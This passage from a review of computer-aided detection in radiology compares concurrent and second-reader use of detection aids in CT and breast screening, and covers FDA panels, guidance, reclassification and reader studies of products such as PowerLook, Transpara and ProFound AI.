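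change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the share of screened people with polyps, which Boone and colleagues took to be 25%. W is the number of false positives that people would accept for one more correct finding. An earlier survey of patients and health professionals put W at six. With these values, a one-point fall in specificity cancels half a point of extra sensitivity. The net benefit was 6.0 points for second-reader use (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.5) and 3.2 points for concurrent reading (−1.9 to 8.3). Boone and colleagues took this as a sign that second-reader use was more accurate, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

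Most of the difference came from polyps of 6 mm or more. Radiologists found 51% of these unaided, 54% with concurrent CAD and 60% with second-reader CAD. For smaller polyps, the two orders gave similar results, 20% and 21%, up from 15% unaided. This pattern fits Beyer's explanation, because experienced radiologists find far more of the larger polyps on their own, so a less careful search would reduce detection of those most. But the radiologists took 8.7 minutes per case with concurrent CAD and 7.9 without it, so if they did search less, checking the marks took up all the time they saved.

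Boone and colleagues also examined results from ten radiologists who had never read CT colonography. With concurrent CAD, these readers identified 53.2% of patients with polyps, up from 39.1% unaided, and their average reading time fell from 11.2 to 8.9 minutes. Specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%. Boone and colleagues suspected that the beginners might have paid less attention to parts of the colon without marks. But all ten had read the same cases unaided two months earlier, so they may have become faster and better partly through practice.

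However, Boone and colleagues cite a study of seven moderately experienced radiologists in which both reading orders improved performance, but concurrent reading improved it more.

Researchers have also tested a modified form of first-reader use in colonography. Boone and colleagues report that Iussich and colleagues (2014) found it as effective as second-reader use, and faster. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, the protocol for a later trial, explains that the radiologist in the 2014 study checked the marks and then quickly reviewed the unmarked parts of the colon for masses and other large lesions that the software had missed. The researchers added this review because CAD was poor at detecting masses. The result therefore supports starting from the marks and then searching separately, which is also a possible way to read concurrently,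 but it does not show that radiologists can safely skip the unmarked colon.

### Radiographers as the source of the marks

Nair and colleagues tested a similar procedure in the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, but with radiographers, the staff who take the scans, marking nodules instead of software. The radiographers had trained in finding nodules and had to reach at least 80% sensitivity on a test set. They read each scan first and recorded what they found. The radiologist then accepted, amended or rejected each finding and searched the scan for anything the radiographer had missed.

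Four radiologists read 369 scans between them. Their mean sensitivity was 77.5% when they read alone and 90.8% when they started from the radiographers' findings. The average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, and false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Nair and colleagues expected a national programme to involve 187,500 scans a year. If each were read once, saving 1.9 minutes per scan would save about 5,900 hours of radiologists' time a year, not counting the time radiographers would spend making the marks.

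The radiologists benefited to very different degrees. One radiologist's sensitivity rose from 62.2% to 84.5% with almost no change in reading time, while the radiologist who started with the highest sensitivity improved only from 89.2% to 90.1%. Another reached 98.2%, but his false positives rose from 0.47 to 1.38 per scan. Nair and colleagues thought this radiologist and others might have been reluctant to reject small spots once a radiographer had recorded them.

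Each radiologist read different patients in the two conditions, but the number of nodules per scan was similar. A second radiologist read every scan, usually unaided if the first had used the radiographer's findings. A nodule that both the radiographer and the first radiologist had missed could therefore still lower the first radiologist's measured sensitivity, which makes the high sensitivity more convincing.

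Nair and colleagues inferred that the radiologists, unlike Beyer's, had if anything become more vigilant. The results don't establish this, because good marks can raise sensitivity even if the radiologist searches less. They do show that concurrent reading can work well when the marks are accurate. The radiologists judged at most 19.8% of any radiographer's findings to be false positives, whereas Nair and colleagues cite about four false marks per scan for CAD. The explicit instruction to search again after reviewing the findings may also have helped.

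### The trade-off and its relevance to mammography

The table gives the main results, with times in minutes per scan. A dash means that no result is available.

| Study | Measure | Unaided | Concurrent | Second-reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormanns, lung | Nodules found by each of two radiologists | – | 52% and 69%; 3.4 min | 57% and 74%; 4.2 min |
| Beyer, lung | Nodules found | 68%; 4.9 min | 68%; 4.6 min | 75%; 5.6 min |
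| Foti, lung (residents read concurrently) | Time only | 2.3 min | 3.3 min | 5.5 min |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, lung | Detection score | – | 0.70; 2.2 min | 0.72; 3.5 min |
| Hsu and colleagues, lung | Nodules found | 64%; 2.6 min | 80%; 2.1 min | 82%; 3.3 min |
| 2022 congress study, lung | AUC; false positives per scan | 0.76; 0.44 | 0.81; 0.55 | 0.81; 0.65 |
| Boone and colleagues, colon, experienced readers | Patients with polyps identified | 57.5%; 7.9 min | 62.1%; 8.7 min | 64.4%; – |
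| Boone and colleagues, colon, inexperienced readers | Patients with polyps identified | 39.1%; 11.2 min | 53.2%; 8.9 min | – |
| Nair and colleagues, lung, radiographers' marks | Nodules found | 77.5%; 9.1 min | 90.8%; 7.2 min | – |

Concurrent reading was 18% to 41% faster than second-reader use in all five lung studies that timed both. Sensitivity was two to seven percentage points higher with second-reader use in the two Münster studies, the study by Hsu and colleagues, and the study of experienced colonography readers. Accuracy was almost the same in both orders in the 2022 congress study. The time saving is therefore well established. Concurrent reading probably does lower sensitivity for some readers and software, but the size of the loss varies a good deal. The difference between the orders was small in the lung studies from 2013 onward, possibly in part because the software was better.

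Concurrent reading does not reliably save time compared with reading without an aid. It was faster for the radiologists in Münster and slower for the experienced colonography readers. It saves time more consistently when compared with second-reader use, which adds a second round of reading.

These findings apply only in part to mammography. A mammogram has four images to examine, so a separate look at the marks takes seconds, and skipping it saves much less time than in CT. The possible loss in detection is also harder to judge from CT, because the lung studies mostly counted nodules and many patients had several (Beyer's 50 scans contained 535). A radiologist who misses one of ten nodules may still order the right follow-up because of the other nine, whereas a woman with breast cancer often has only one visible lesion. Most small nodules are also harmless, so finding more of them does not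 necessarily mean finding more cancers.

Radiologists in the CT studies also had good reason to keep searching beyond the marks, because abnormalities were common. Two-thirds of the scans that Nair and colleagues used contained a nodule, and more than half of the colonography cases had a polyp, but fewer than one in 100 screening mammograms shows a cancer. Evans and colleagues found that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, so the loss from concurrent reading could be larger in breast screening than in these studies.

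For breast cancers that the radiologist sees but dismisses, when a mark appears may matter less than whether the radiologist believes it. The CT results are more relevant to tomosynthesis, where the radiologist also scrolls through a stack of slices and a second look takes a lot of time.

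## Tomosynthesis and the first approvals for concurrent reading, 2008 to 2017

In the decade after ImageChecker, most manufacturers that applied to the FDA presented their software as a second reader. The agency approved the first aids for concurrent reading of breast images in 2016 and 2017. By then the agency had worked out how manufacturers should test such aids, and tomosynthesis had given radiologists a new reason to want them.

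### The panel of March 2008

On 4 and 5 March 2008, the FDA asked its Radiological Devices Panel how manufacturers should test detection aids for mammography, chest imaging and CT colonography. The manufacturers wanted a quick answer. Several told AuntMinnie that the agency had neither approved nor rejected any of the applications they had submitted in 2007 (*CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck*).

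Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, warned that radiologists in a sequential study may subconsciously compete with the software and search harder than usual, Medical Device Daily reported. He suggested a washout period between the two readings to reduce this effect. Separate sessions can also keep radiologists from relying on marks they expect to see later, provided they know that the software will show none in the unaided session.

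The FDA also asked the panel about using sham CAD, which places the same number of marks at random, as a control. Radiologists in both arms would then expect marks and look at the images again, so any difference in the cancers they found would come from where the marks were. The comparison could not show whether expecting marks weakens the first look, because both arms would expect them.

On the second day the panel discussed chest CAD. Sophie Paquerault of the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation said that radiologists did not all use the software in the same order, and that second-reader use of chest CAD "may not be adequately controlled at the software level", according to Medical Device Daily. She apparently meant that the software did not make radiologists read without it first, as its label required. She therefore thought manufacturers might have to test chest X-ray aids in every reading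 order.

Her remark was about chest images, but it also applied to mammography. She also said that prompts on chest X-rays might lead radiologists to stop before examining everything, and that prompts on CT might make them less interested in abnormalities the software was not designed to detect. An aid that marks only some kinds of breast cancer carries the second risk too.

The panel agreed that reading order mattered. It recommended that the FDA require makers of mammography CAD to test their products with both sequential and concurrent reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*.

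This advice met a legal objection. The products' labels did not mention concurrent reading, so testing it would mean testing an off-label use, one the FDA had not approved. Pat Milbank, a regulatory consultant, told Medical Device Daily that sequential reading had been the standard since the first approvals and that the agency had no authority to demand off-label studies. She expected the vast majority of radiologists to follow the label, although she knew of recent articles suggesting that some looked at the marks while reading to save time. Daniel Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, considered the legal question a close call. He added that manufacturers could do little about such a demand in practice, because a lawsuit would take so much time and money.

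The objection was about what the FDA could require, and it did not address the panel's practical worry. If some radiologists were reading concurrently with a product that its maker had tested only as a second reader, the maker's study could not show how many cancers those radiologists found or missed.

### A study design for each reading order

The FDA published draft guidance in October 2009 and took it to the panel on 18 November. Manufacturers had grown more impatient. Stephen Vastagh of the Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance, an industry group, said the agency had not cleared or approved a new CAD product since October 2006, despite an estimated 10 to 20 applications (Medical Device Daily, 2009).

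The panel mainly discussed whether a new or modified product needed a study with radiologists or whether standalone testing was enough. In standalone testing, the software marks a set of images and researchers count the abnormalities it finds. The panel mostly agreed that a manufacturer should run a clinical study if the new software found fewer true abnormalities than before. It was less sure what to do if the software made more false marks, which some members thought might distract the reader from real findings. In AuntMinnie's *FDA takes baby steps in reclassifying FFDM CAD systems*, Julian Marshall of Hologic welcomed the panel's support for properly conducted standalone testing.

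Relying on standalone tests is reasonable for a small update to a product that radiologists have already tested. But these tests measure only the software, and there was evidence to support the members who worried about distraction. In the experiments by Zheng's group, radiologists found fewer of the unmarked lesions when there were more false prompts. An update that marks a few more cancers and many more harmless spots could therefore look like an improvement in a standalone test but make radiologists miss more of the cancers it doesn't mark.

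Leonard Glassman, who had chaired the 2008 meeting, also argued that the FDA should move mammography CAD from class III, which has the strictest requirements, to class II, its category for moderate-risk devices. The agency did not do so until 2020.

FDA issued the final guidance in July 2012. In the notice announcing it, *Guidances for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2012), the agency wrote that it had revised the drafts in response to written comments and the two panel meetings. Manufacturers may depart from the guidance's recommendations if they can meet the legal requirements another way.

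In the current version, from 2022, the FDA begins its list of factors that may affect a reader's performance with the timing of the aid. The others are the size and shape of the marks, their number, and whether the reader knows which abnormalities the software is designed to mark. The agency then recommends a different type of study for each reading order:

| | Second-reader use only | Concurrent reading |
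|---|---|---|
| Design | Sequential | Crossover |
| Unaided read | Conventional reading without the aid | Conventional reading without the aid |
| Aided read | Immediately afterwards, possibly in the same session | In a separate session, with the output available throughout |
| Gap between readings of the same case | None needed | At least four weeks, so that readers do not remember the case |

Under the guidance, manufacturers should test the software the way they intend radiologists to use it. A company selling a second reader therefore does not have to run the test of concurrent reading that the 2008 panel wanted. This avoids the off-label objection, but it leaves the effect of radiologists ignoring the label unmeasured.

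The crossover design gives a better baseline. In the earlier example, where the marks only made up for a weaker first look, a sequential study would show a gain of 13 cancers from the aid, whereas a crossover study would correctly show no gain. The FDA thus recommends the more informative crossover design for concurrent aids and the less informative sequential design for second-reader aids, even though second-reader use depends on the quality of the first look.

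A sequential study is practical because the radiologist reads each case in full only once. The same person's judgement also varies less over a few minutes than between sessions a month apart, which makes a small effect of the marks easier to detect. The FDA also suggests double reading by two clinicians as a possible control for second-reader aids.

A crossover study measures only the net effect. If the aid helps radiologists find five overlooked cancers and makes them miss five others, the study will show no change. To separate the two effects, researchers must examine the cancers that the aid did not mark, and ordinary test sets contain few of these when the software is good. The FDA advises manufacturers against choosing extra cases based on how the software performed on them. This stops a company from filling a test with cancers its product finds easily, but it also rules out a set like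 the one Alberdi and colleagues used, which included many cancers the software had missed.

### Tomosynthesis and the case for saving time

A tomosynthesis examination can have hundreds of images, and radiologists who adopted the technique complained about how long the images took to read, according to Medtech Insight's *iCAD Touts PMA-Approved Tool As Time-Saver For 3D Breast Assessment*. Manufacturers of detection aids had mainly promised to find cancers that radiologists overlooked, but now they could also offer to shorten reading times.

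In 2008 the FDA had already asked its panel whether studies of mammography and lung CAD should compare reading times with and without the aid, and whether shorter reading times might be one benefit of CAD for CT colonography.

Second-reader use cannot save time, because it adds a round of checking to a complete unaided read. An aid sold to save time therefore has to be available during the read and let the radiologist spend less time on some part of it. With tomosynthesis, that part is most likely scrolling through the slices.

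Aiming to save reading time also changes what counts as success. An aid that adds to the radiologist's work has to find more cancers to be worthwhile, but one that reduces the work can be worthwhile if accuracy stays about the same. Its manufacturer can therefore set out to show that radiologists are not appreciably less accurate when they use it. The clinic gains the time saved, while the patient benefits only indirectly, for example if her results come sooner or if more women can be examined. She also bears the risk that the faster reading misses something.

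### QVCAD for breast ultrasound

The first of these aids was for ultrasound. On 9 November 2016, the FDA (2016) approved QView Medical's QVCAD to help readers search three-dimensional images from automated breast ultrasound. The approval covered its use in women with dense breasts whose mammograms had shown nothing suspicious, to find lesions that mammography could not show.

QView Medical announced QVCAD as the first CAD system that the FDA had approved for concurrent reading through its premarket approval process. According to QView Medical (2016), the software uses deep learning and displays marks and a summary picture, called the C-thru Navigator, alongside the original images. The FDA was less explicit about concurrent reading. It described an aid to the reader "during screening procedures" and did not require the initial reading to be complete, as ImageChecker's indication did.

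QView Medical (2018) later reported that the software had cut interpretation time by 33% while maintaining diagnostic accuracy in a study at the University of Chicago. The manufacturer's press release is weak evidence about accuracy, because "maintaining" it can include a small loss if the study allows for one. Such a loss would matter for these women because their mammograms have already come back clear, and they may have no other test before the next round that could reveal a lesion missed on ultrasound.

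### How PowerLook Tomo Detection works

On 24 March 2017 the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for concurrent use with GE's SenoClaire tomosynthesis system. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017), no other concurrent aid for mammography or tomosynthesis existed at the time.

SenoClaire condenses the stack of slices from each tomosynthesis view into one synthetic 2D image. This image gives the radiologist a quick overview, but tissue at different depths overlaps in it, as in an ordinary mammogram, and can hide a mass that is clear on a single slice.

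PowerLook searches the slices for masses, distortions and asymmetries, and selects up to five places in each volume (the full stack of slices for one view of one breast). It then blends the tissue from those places into the synthetic image and removes the structures above and below that overlap them. A mass that was faint in the original image is easier to see in the enhanced one. The radiologist can go straight from that place to the matching slice and confirm or dismiss the finding there.

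The software prompts the radiologist by changing the image itself rather than adding separate marks. This might make the transition from overview to slices smoother, but it also means the radiologist sees an image in which the software has already determined what stands out.

The limit of five came from customers who tried prototypes and felt that more would be distracting. Almost all of the enhanced places are harmless, and the FDA put the false-positive rate in women without disease at 100%. A radiologist using PowerLook will therefore rarely if ever see the blank output that seemed to reassure British readers using ImageChecker, though the lack of enhancement at a particular place could still reassure the radiologist.

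PowerLook does not detect calcifications. In standalone testing it found 48 of 52 malignant lesions with a soft-tissue component (92%). When the count included 16 lesions that consisted only of calcifications, it found 48 of 68 (71%).

To test the blending, the radiologist who had established the correct diagnosis for each case judged which lesions a colleague could detect without knowing they were there. The radiologist judged 27 of the 52 soft-tissue lesions detectable on the ordinary synthetic image and 47 on the enhanced one. The difference is large, but it is one person's opinion, and it is hard to judge how conspicuous a lesion is after learning where to look.

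### The reader study

The evidence for approval came from a crossover study. Twenty American radiologists each read 240 cases once with PowerLook and once without, at least four weeks apart. Nine of them spent at least three-quarters of their working time on breast imaging. Sixty-one of the women had cancer, 57 had had a biopsy with a benign result, 20 had been recalled and cleared without a biopsy, and 102 had normal or plainly benign images. The radiologists did not see earlier mammograms or patient histories.

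iCAD had to show two things. The radiologists had to read faster with the aid, and their average AUC had to be non-inferior, which meant that the 95% confidence interval for the change had to stay above −0.05. The study met both requirements:

| Average of 20 radiologists | Without PowerLook | With PowerLook |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| Sensitivity, all 61 women with cancer | 84.7% | 87.1% |
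| Sensitivity, 48 cancers with a soft-tissue finding | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, 13 cancers with calcifications only | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 52.7% | 50.9% |

Reading time fell by 29.2% (95% confidence interval 21.1% to 36.5%), or an average of 19.6 seconds per case. That would save about 20 minutes over 60 examinations.

The AUC rose by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.030. This rules out a serious average loss of accuracy in these conditions, but it does not establish a gain. The test was fairly lenient, since PowerLook would still have passed if the AUC had fallen by almost 0.03 with an interval of the same width. iCAD then tested whether the radiologists detected a larger share of the malignant lesions with the aid, but could not show that they did (p = 0.14).

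The changes in sensitivity and specificity amount to about 29 more correct recalls and 64 more false ones across all the readings. The balance would be worse in a clinic, where a far larger share of women do not have cancer. If both changes held in English screening, the aid would lead to about 80 additional false recalls for each additional cancer detected. That figure is only an illustration, because both differences were small enough to be doubtful and the radiologists recalled nearly half of the women without cancer, which they would not do in practice. They probably recalled so many because another radiologist had already found something suspicious in many of these women, and because the study counted a rating of "probably benign" as a recall.

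### Where the saved time came from

Both arms included the ordinary synthetic image and all the slices. The aided radiologists also had the enhanced image, yet they finished sooner. If blending hid something, they could find it on the ordinary image. The result does not cover clinics that display only the enhanced image.

Part of the time saving may have come from the link between the enhanced image and the slices, which spares the radiologist from scrolling back and forth to find the right depth. That would be harmless, but radiologists may also have scrolled through the rest of the stack faster, or stopped sooner, after checking the enhanced places. Measuring only total reading time cannot separate the two effects.

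The radiologists' expectations could also have contributed. They knew that the study was timing them and that the software was meant to make them faster, although they did not see their times. A radiologist who wants to give a new product a fair trial might hurry a little when using it, or take more care without it. The timing also left out recording findings, which takes time in a clinic and could take longer with an aid that leads to more recalls.

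The cancers that showed only as calcifications provide a limited check on whether the aid weakened the radiologists' own search. PowerLook never enhances calcifications, so the radiologists had to find these 13 cancers themselves. Their sensitivity for them was 88.1% without the aid and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two readings out of 260. If the enhanced image had seriously distracted the radiologists from everything else, they would probably have missed more of these cancers when using it.

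This result is encouraging, but it is based on only 13 cancers, and calcifications may be a special case. Radiologists who know that an aid ignores calcifications have a reason to search for them separately. They have less reason to keep searching for masses, because the aid usually finds those, so the greater danger is a mass or distortion that the software misses. In standalone testing, PowerLook missed the cancer in only four of the 48 women with a soft-tissue finding, too few to measure how well radiologists using it find cancers that the software misses.

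The soft-tissue results are also consistent with some loss of that kind. The radiologists missed 16.3% of these cancers without PowerLook and 12.9% with it, a reduction of only about a fifth, even though the aid detected the cancer in 44 of the 48 women. The averages fit two explanations. The radiologists may have looked at many of the enhanced cancers and judged them harmless, as readers often did with CAD marks. They may also have found more of the enhanced cancers and fewer of the others.

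### What the FDA accepted

The FDA found several faults in the study and wrote that some would have prevented approval without further analyses by iCAD. The company had left out 50 cases in which its reference radiologist disagreed with the hospital that supplied them. Such cases are likely to be harder than average, and including them might have worsened PowerLook's results. Eighteen of the 57 women with benign biopsies also lacked the follow-up that the agency wanted. iCAD estimated statistically how the missing information could have changed the outcome, and the main conclusions held.

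Another weakness was that iCAD had analysed accuracy and reading time separately, so there was, in the FDA's words, "no penalty" for reading a case faster and getting it wrong. Suppose a radiologist finds a cancer in 70 seconds without the aid, then misses it in 40 seconds with the aid. This counts as 30 seconds saved. The miss lowers the average accuracy, but a cancer that another radiologist finds only with the aid can offset it. A fairer measure would have been the time saved on cases that the radiologist read correctly both times.

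The FDA considered the radiologist's search in its warnings. It cautioned that blended areas could obscure other areas of interest visible on the ordinary synthetic image. The visibility test gave a small sign of this: the reference radiologist judged all 16 calcification-only lesions visible on the ordinary image, but only 15 on the enhanced one. The FDA also warned that radiologists might rely too heavily on the absence of CAD findings and not examine the slices sufficiently. It said a complete review of all the images was necessary because PowerLook ignores calcifications and misses some other lesions.

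That requirement is hard to reconcile with the claimed benefit, because a radiologist who is short of time can most easily save some by doing less of the complete review. The 1998 rule had at least required that review to come before the marks appeared, whereas radiologists using PowerLook could do it before, after or while looking at the enhanced places. In its approval letter, the FDA (2017) required the label to state what training or experience practitioners needed to use the device, but training can only encourage a full search.

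The agency considered the risk of over-reliance acceptable because the device is an aid and the radiologist always makes the final decision. That is a fair argument when the software highlights something harmless, since the radiologist can look at the slice and dismiss it. But if the software leaves a cancer unenhanced and the radiologist scrolls past it, the argument is poor because the radiologist makes the final decision without having seen the cancer.

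The FDA did not consult its advisory panel about PowerLook, saying that the application largely repeated information the panel had already reviewed. It had given the same reason for MammoReader and the Kodak product. The reason was more convincing for those products, because they followed ImageChecker's reading order. The panel had discussed concurrent reading in 2008, but it had advised testing both reading orders, and iCAD's study compared concurrent reading only with unaided reading. The study therefore could not show whether radiologists would have found more of the cancers by searching the slices first and then opening the enhanced image.

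## Deep-learning products and AI output shown during the read, 2018 to 2026

PowerLook Tomo Detection reached the market through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, in which the manufacturer must show from its own evidence that the product is safe and effective. Most breast AI since then has taken the less demanding 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the predicate). Over the same years, concurrent reading went from a novelty to the usual indication for these products.

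### The lighter route

In June 2018 the FDA proposed moving detection aids for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays from class III to class II, so that their makers could use 510(k). The agency justified the change in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) by noting that it had approved 11 of these products since 1998 and had received no reports of injuries or malfunctions in the previous ten years. It also already regulated aids for lung nodules and colon polyps on CT as class II.

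This record is reassuring about software faults, but it contains little information about how radiologists search. If the marks lead a radiologist to search less carefully and miss a cancer, the case looks like any other missed cancer, and nobody has a reason to report the device.

The FDA recognised that reading order mattered. Its proposal listed five risks: false positives, false negatives, use on unsuitable patients or images, device failure, and "not following the appropriate reading protocol", which could lower sensitivity. It required performance testing and labelling to control false positives and false negatives, but only labelling to control the protocol risk. The manufacturer has to describe the intended protocol and the training that teaches it.

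One commenter wanted the FDA to require periodic retraining in the reading protocol and, where necessary, data from clinics to check that products performed acceptably. The FDA refused both requests in its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), which took effect on 21 February that year. It considered the labelling sufficient and had seen no signals in nearly 20 years suggesting that post-approval studies were necessary. Two large American registry studies had by then found no gain in sensitivity from CAD, but the FDA seems to have been thinking of injuries and malfunctions rather than aids that fail to help.

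The order therefore puts duties on manufacturers but does little to control how radiologists use the aid. A manufacturer must describe a reading sequence, but it need not build software that withholds the marks until the radiologist has finished, or that records when they appeared. It must show in performance tests that readers improve when they use the aid as instructed, but it need not test what happens when they ignore the instructions.

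The best-known AI products for breast screening predate this order. In 2018 the FDA created a separate class II category for software that both detects and assesses findings, when it authorised OsteoDetect, a program for finding wrist fractures. On 21 November that year it cleared Transpara, a mammography product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, with OsteoDetect as the predicate. In the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *K181704 · Screenpoint Medical B.V. · QDQ · Nov 21, 2018 · Radiology*, ScreenPoint argued that the differences in disease, images and patients between the two products raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

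The comparison between wrist X-rays and mammograms is doubtful for search, because a doctor looking at a wrist X-ray usually knows that the patient has hurt the wrist, whereas a screening radiologist examines more than 100 women for each cancer. But ScreenPoint also tested Transpara with radiologists reading mammograms, so it did not rely on the comparison alone.

### When radiologists may see the output

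The FDA's documents for five products show how far the 1998 rule has receded:

| Product (year of document) | Images | When the radiologist may see the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 2.1 (2024) | 2D mammograms and tomosynthesis | Before, during or after their own reading | Marked regions scored 1 to 100; exam score of 1 to 10, or low, intermediate or elevated |
| ProFound Detection 4.0 (2024) | Tomosynthesis | During the read | Up to three marks per view; findings and case scored 0% to 100% |
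| Genius AI Detection 2.0 (2024) | Tomosynthesis | During the read | Marked findings with scores; case score |
| MammoScreen, first version (2020) | 2D mammograms | During the read | Marked findings; scores for each finding, breast and examination |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG (2021) | 2D mammograms | After an initial read | Marked areas with scores |

Lunit's deep-learning product is an exception. It is still indicated for second-reader use, in which physicians complete their own read first.

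ScreenPoint interprets concurrent use most broadly. In the FDA summary for Transpara 2.1, the company writes that users decide how to fit the software into their reading and may use it before they look at the images themselves. Because this protocol permits any reading order, a radiologist who starts from the marks is following it, and there is little risk of the departures from protocol that concerned the FDA in 2018. The summary does warn that Transpara does not replace the physician's own review.

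iCAD gives more definite instructions, and they are almost the reverse of ImageChecker's. According to iCAD's *ProFound AI DBT 3.1.(1-3) Software Labeling and User Manual* (2024), the radiologist should have the marks on when reviewing the tomosynthesis images. The manual recommends looking at any 2D images first, which gives the radiologist a partial look without marks. But most of the search in tomosynthesis takes place in the slices, where the marks are already visible.

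iCAD still keeps the other half of the old rule, telling radiologists not to change a decision to investigate a finding because the software did not detect it. But a radiologist who reads with the marks on may not have made a decision before seeing them.

iCAD advises radiologists to use a finding's score to help judge whether it is malignant, so a low score can count against further tests. A missing mark is not supposed to, even though it means the software rated that area less suspicious than one it marked with a low score. Radiologists may have trouble giving weight to a low score but none to a missing mark.

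### Marks, scores and sorted lists

Deep-learning products make fewer false marks than older CAD, but how many fewer depends on the setting. In the 2018 tests that Innolitics reproduces, Transpara made 0.033 false soft-tissue marks and 0.23 false calcification marks per image, or about 0.13 and 0.92 per four-image mammogram. ImageChecker had made 1.5 and 1.0 in the trial by Gilbert and colleagues. Almost all of the reduction was therefore in soft tissue, where ScreenPoint had chosen to mark only the most suspicious lesions.

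As a result of that choice, the 2018 version of Transpara marked 72% of malignant soft-tissue lesions, so radiologists had to find more than a quarter of soft-tissue cancers without the help of a mark. ImageChecker was set to mark about 85% of malignant masses, but the test images differed, so these figures do not show which program was better.

Later products draw more attention to each finding. In iCAD's reader study, the software outlined each suspicious area on every slice of the view, boldly on the slice where it had detected the area and faintly on the others. The radiologist could click the outline to jump to the detection slice. According to the FDA summary, Hologic's Genius AI Detection places a mark inside the lesion with a score beside it, and radiologists can turn the marks off. It can also zoom in on the marked area automatically.

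The scores are easy to misread. ProFound displays its case score as a percentage, but iCAD calculated it for a population in which half the women have cancer. In that population, a woman with a score of 80% is four times as likely to have cancer as not. In English screening, where about nine women in 1,000 have cancer, the same score gives odds of 4 × 9/991, or a probability of about 3.5%. The manual states that the score is not a clinical probability of malignancy.

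Transpara gives each exam a score from 1 to 10 rather than a percentage. ScreenPoint set the categories so that each contains about a tenth of screening mammograms, and 78% of the cancers found by screening scored 10. Among 1,000 women, about 100 would score 10, and at the English detection rate seven of them would have cancer. Two of the other 900 would also have cancer, or one in 450. The true risk in that group is probably higher, because this calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found, and the ones they miss may also be harder for software to detect.

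Clinics can also use case scores to sort the list of examinations waiting for a radiologist. Products from both iCAD and Hologic support this. The FDA treats software that only sorts cases as a separate type of device, but in these products sorting is an extra function of a detection aid.

Sorting cases by AI score can affect the search before the radiologist opens an image. A radiologist reading the lowest-scoring cases knows that almost none will contain cancer, and Evans and colleagues found that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. This suggests that radiologists might search those cases less well even with all marks turned off, although the study did not test sorted lists. The women affected would be those whose cancers the software had also missed, and there would be few of them if the scores are accurate.

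### Asking the software about a place

An aid that works only on request lets the radiologist search first. Researchers in Nijmegen developed this idea for mammography before deep learning. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), Samulski and colleagues gave nine readers, four of them screening radiologists, 120 cases. Forty contained a malignant mass that screening had missed. Readers could select a location on the image, and the program displayed its rating if it had detected something there.

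At low false-positive rates, the readers' average sensitivity rose from 25% to 35%. They took about 85 seconds per case with or without the aid. Hupse and colleagues followed this in 2013 with *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, in which readers improved with the interactive system but not with ordinary prompts.

Nico Karssemeijer, who worked on both studies, was ScreenPoint's chief executive when the FDA cleared Transpara. The 2018 version kept the interactive method that had worked in Nijmegen. A radiologist could select a region, and if Transpara had a finding there, it displayed the level of suspicion and the matching region in the other view of the breast. Radiologists could also turn on ordinary marks, which had not worked in Nijmegen, and see an overall score for the exam.

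An aid that answers only when the radiologist asks about a specific spot cannot reveal a cancer the radiologist overlooked, as a permanently visible mark can. But the radiologist has to find the spot first, so the aid gives less reason to shorten the search. A radiologist may still ask about every faint shadow instead of judging it, or take the lack of an answer as proof that the shadow is harmless.

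The FDA's documents suggest that on-request use has become less central to Transpara. The 2018 indication described region scores "displayed upon the physician's query". By 2024, the indication for Transpara 2.1 listed marked locations with scores, without mentioning a query. Other companies build the screens on which radiologists see Transpara's results, so some screens may still display a score only when the radiologist asks for it.

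### Reader studies of concurrent AI

In ScreenPoint's study, which Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues published in 2019, 14 American radiologists read 240 women's mammograms with and without Transpara, at least a month apart. One hundred of the women had cancer. The average AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.886 with the software (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.010 to 0.030), and 12 of the 14 radiologists improved. Reading time hardly changed, at 146 seconds without the software and 149 with it.

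These radiologists had the marks and scores as well as their own reading of the images, yet their average AUC was no higher than the 0.887 that Transpara achieved alone. Ideally, two readers who miss different cancers should do better together than either does separately. The radiologists may have rejected some correct advice, as readers did with CAD, or followed some that was wrong, but the averages don't show which.

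ScreenPoint later tested the software on tomosynthesis with 18 radiologists and 240 examinations. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863, according to Innolitics' *K193229 · Screenpoint Medical B.V. · QDQ · Mar 5, 2020 · Radiology*.

iCAD reported larger gains for ProFound AI, which marks calcifications as well as the soft-tissue lesions that PowerLook enhanced. Twenty-four radiologists read 260 tomosynthesis cases, 65 of them with cancer, in two sessions at least four weeks apart:

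| Average of 24 radiologists | Without ProFound AI | With ProFound AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.795 | 0.852 |
| Sensitivity | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 62.7% | 69.6% |

Conant and colleagues reported in 2019 that average reading time fell by 52.7%, from 64 seconds without the software to 30 seconds with it. As in the PowerLook study, the radiologists knew that iCAD was timing them and that the product was meant to make them faster.

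The rise in specificity is welcome, but it could not have happened under the 1998 rule, which allowed the marks only to add recalls. The radiologists must have decided against recalling some women they would have recalled without the software. Specificity rose by 8.4 percentage points among the 109 women whose original examinations had shown nothing that needed recall. The software was negative for about half of these women, and a negative result may well have reassured the radiologists. Relying on that result avoids unnecessary tests when the software is right, but it would also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer that the software had missed.

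Hologic's results for an earlier version of Genius AI Detection were less favourable on time and recalls. *Genius AI Detection Solution* reports that radiologists took 52.0 seconds per case with the software and 46.3 without it. They recalled 25.8% of the women without cancer when using the software and 23.4% when reading unaided.

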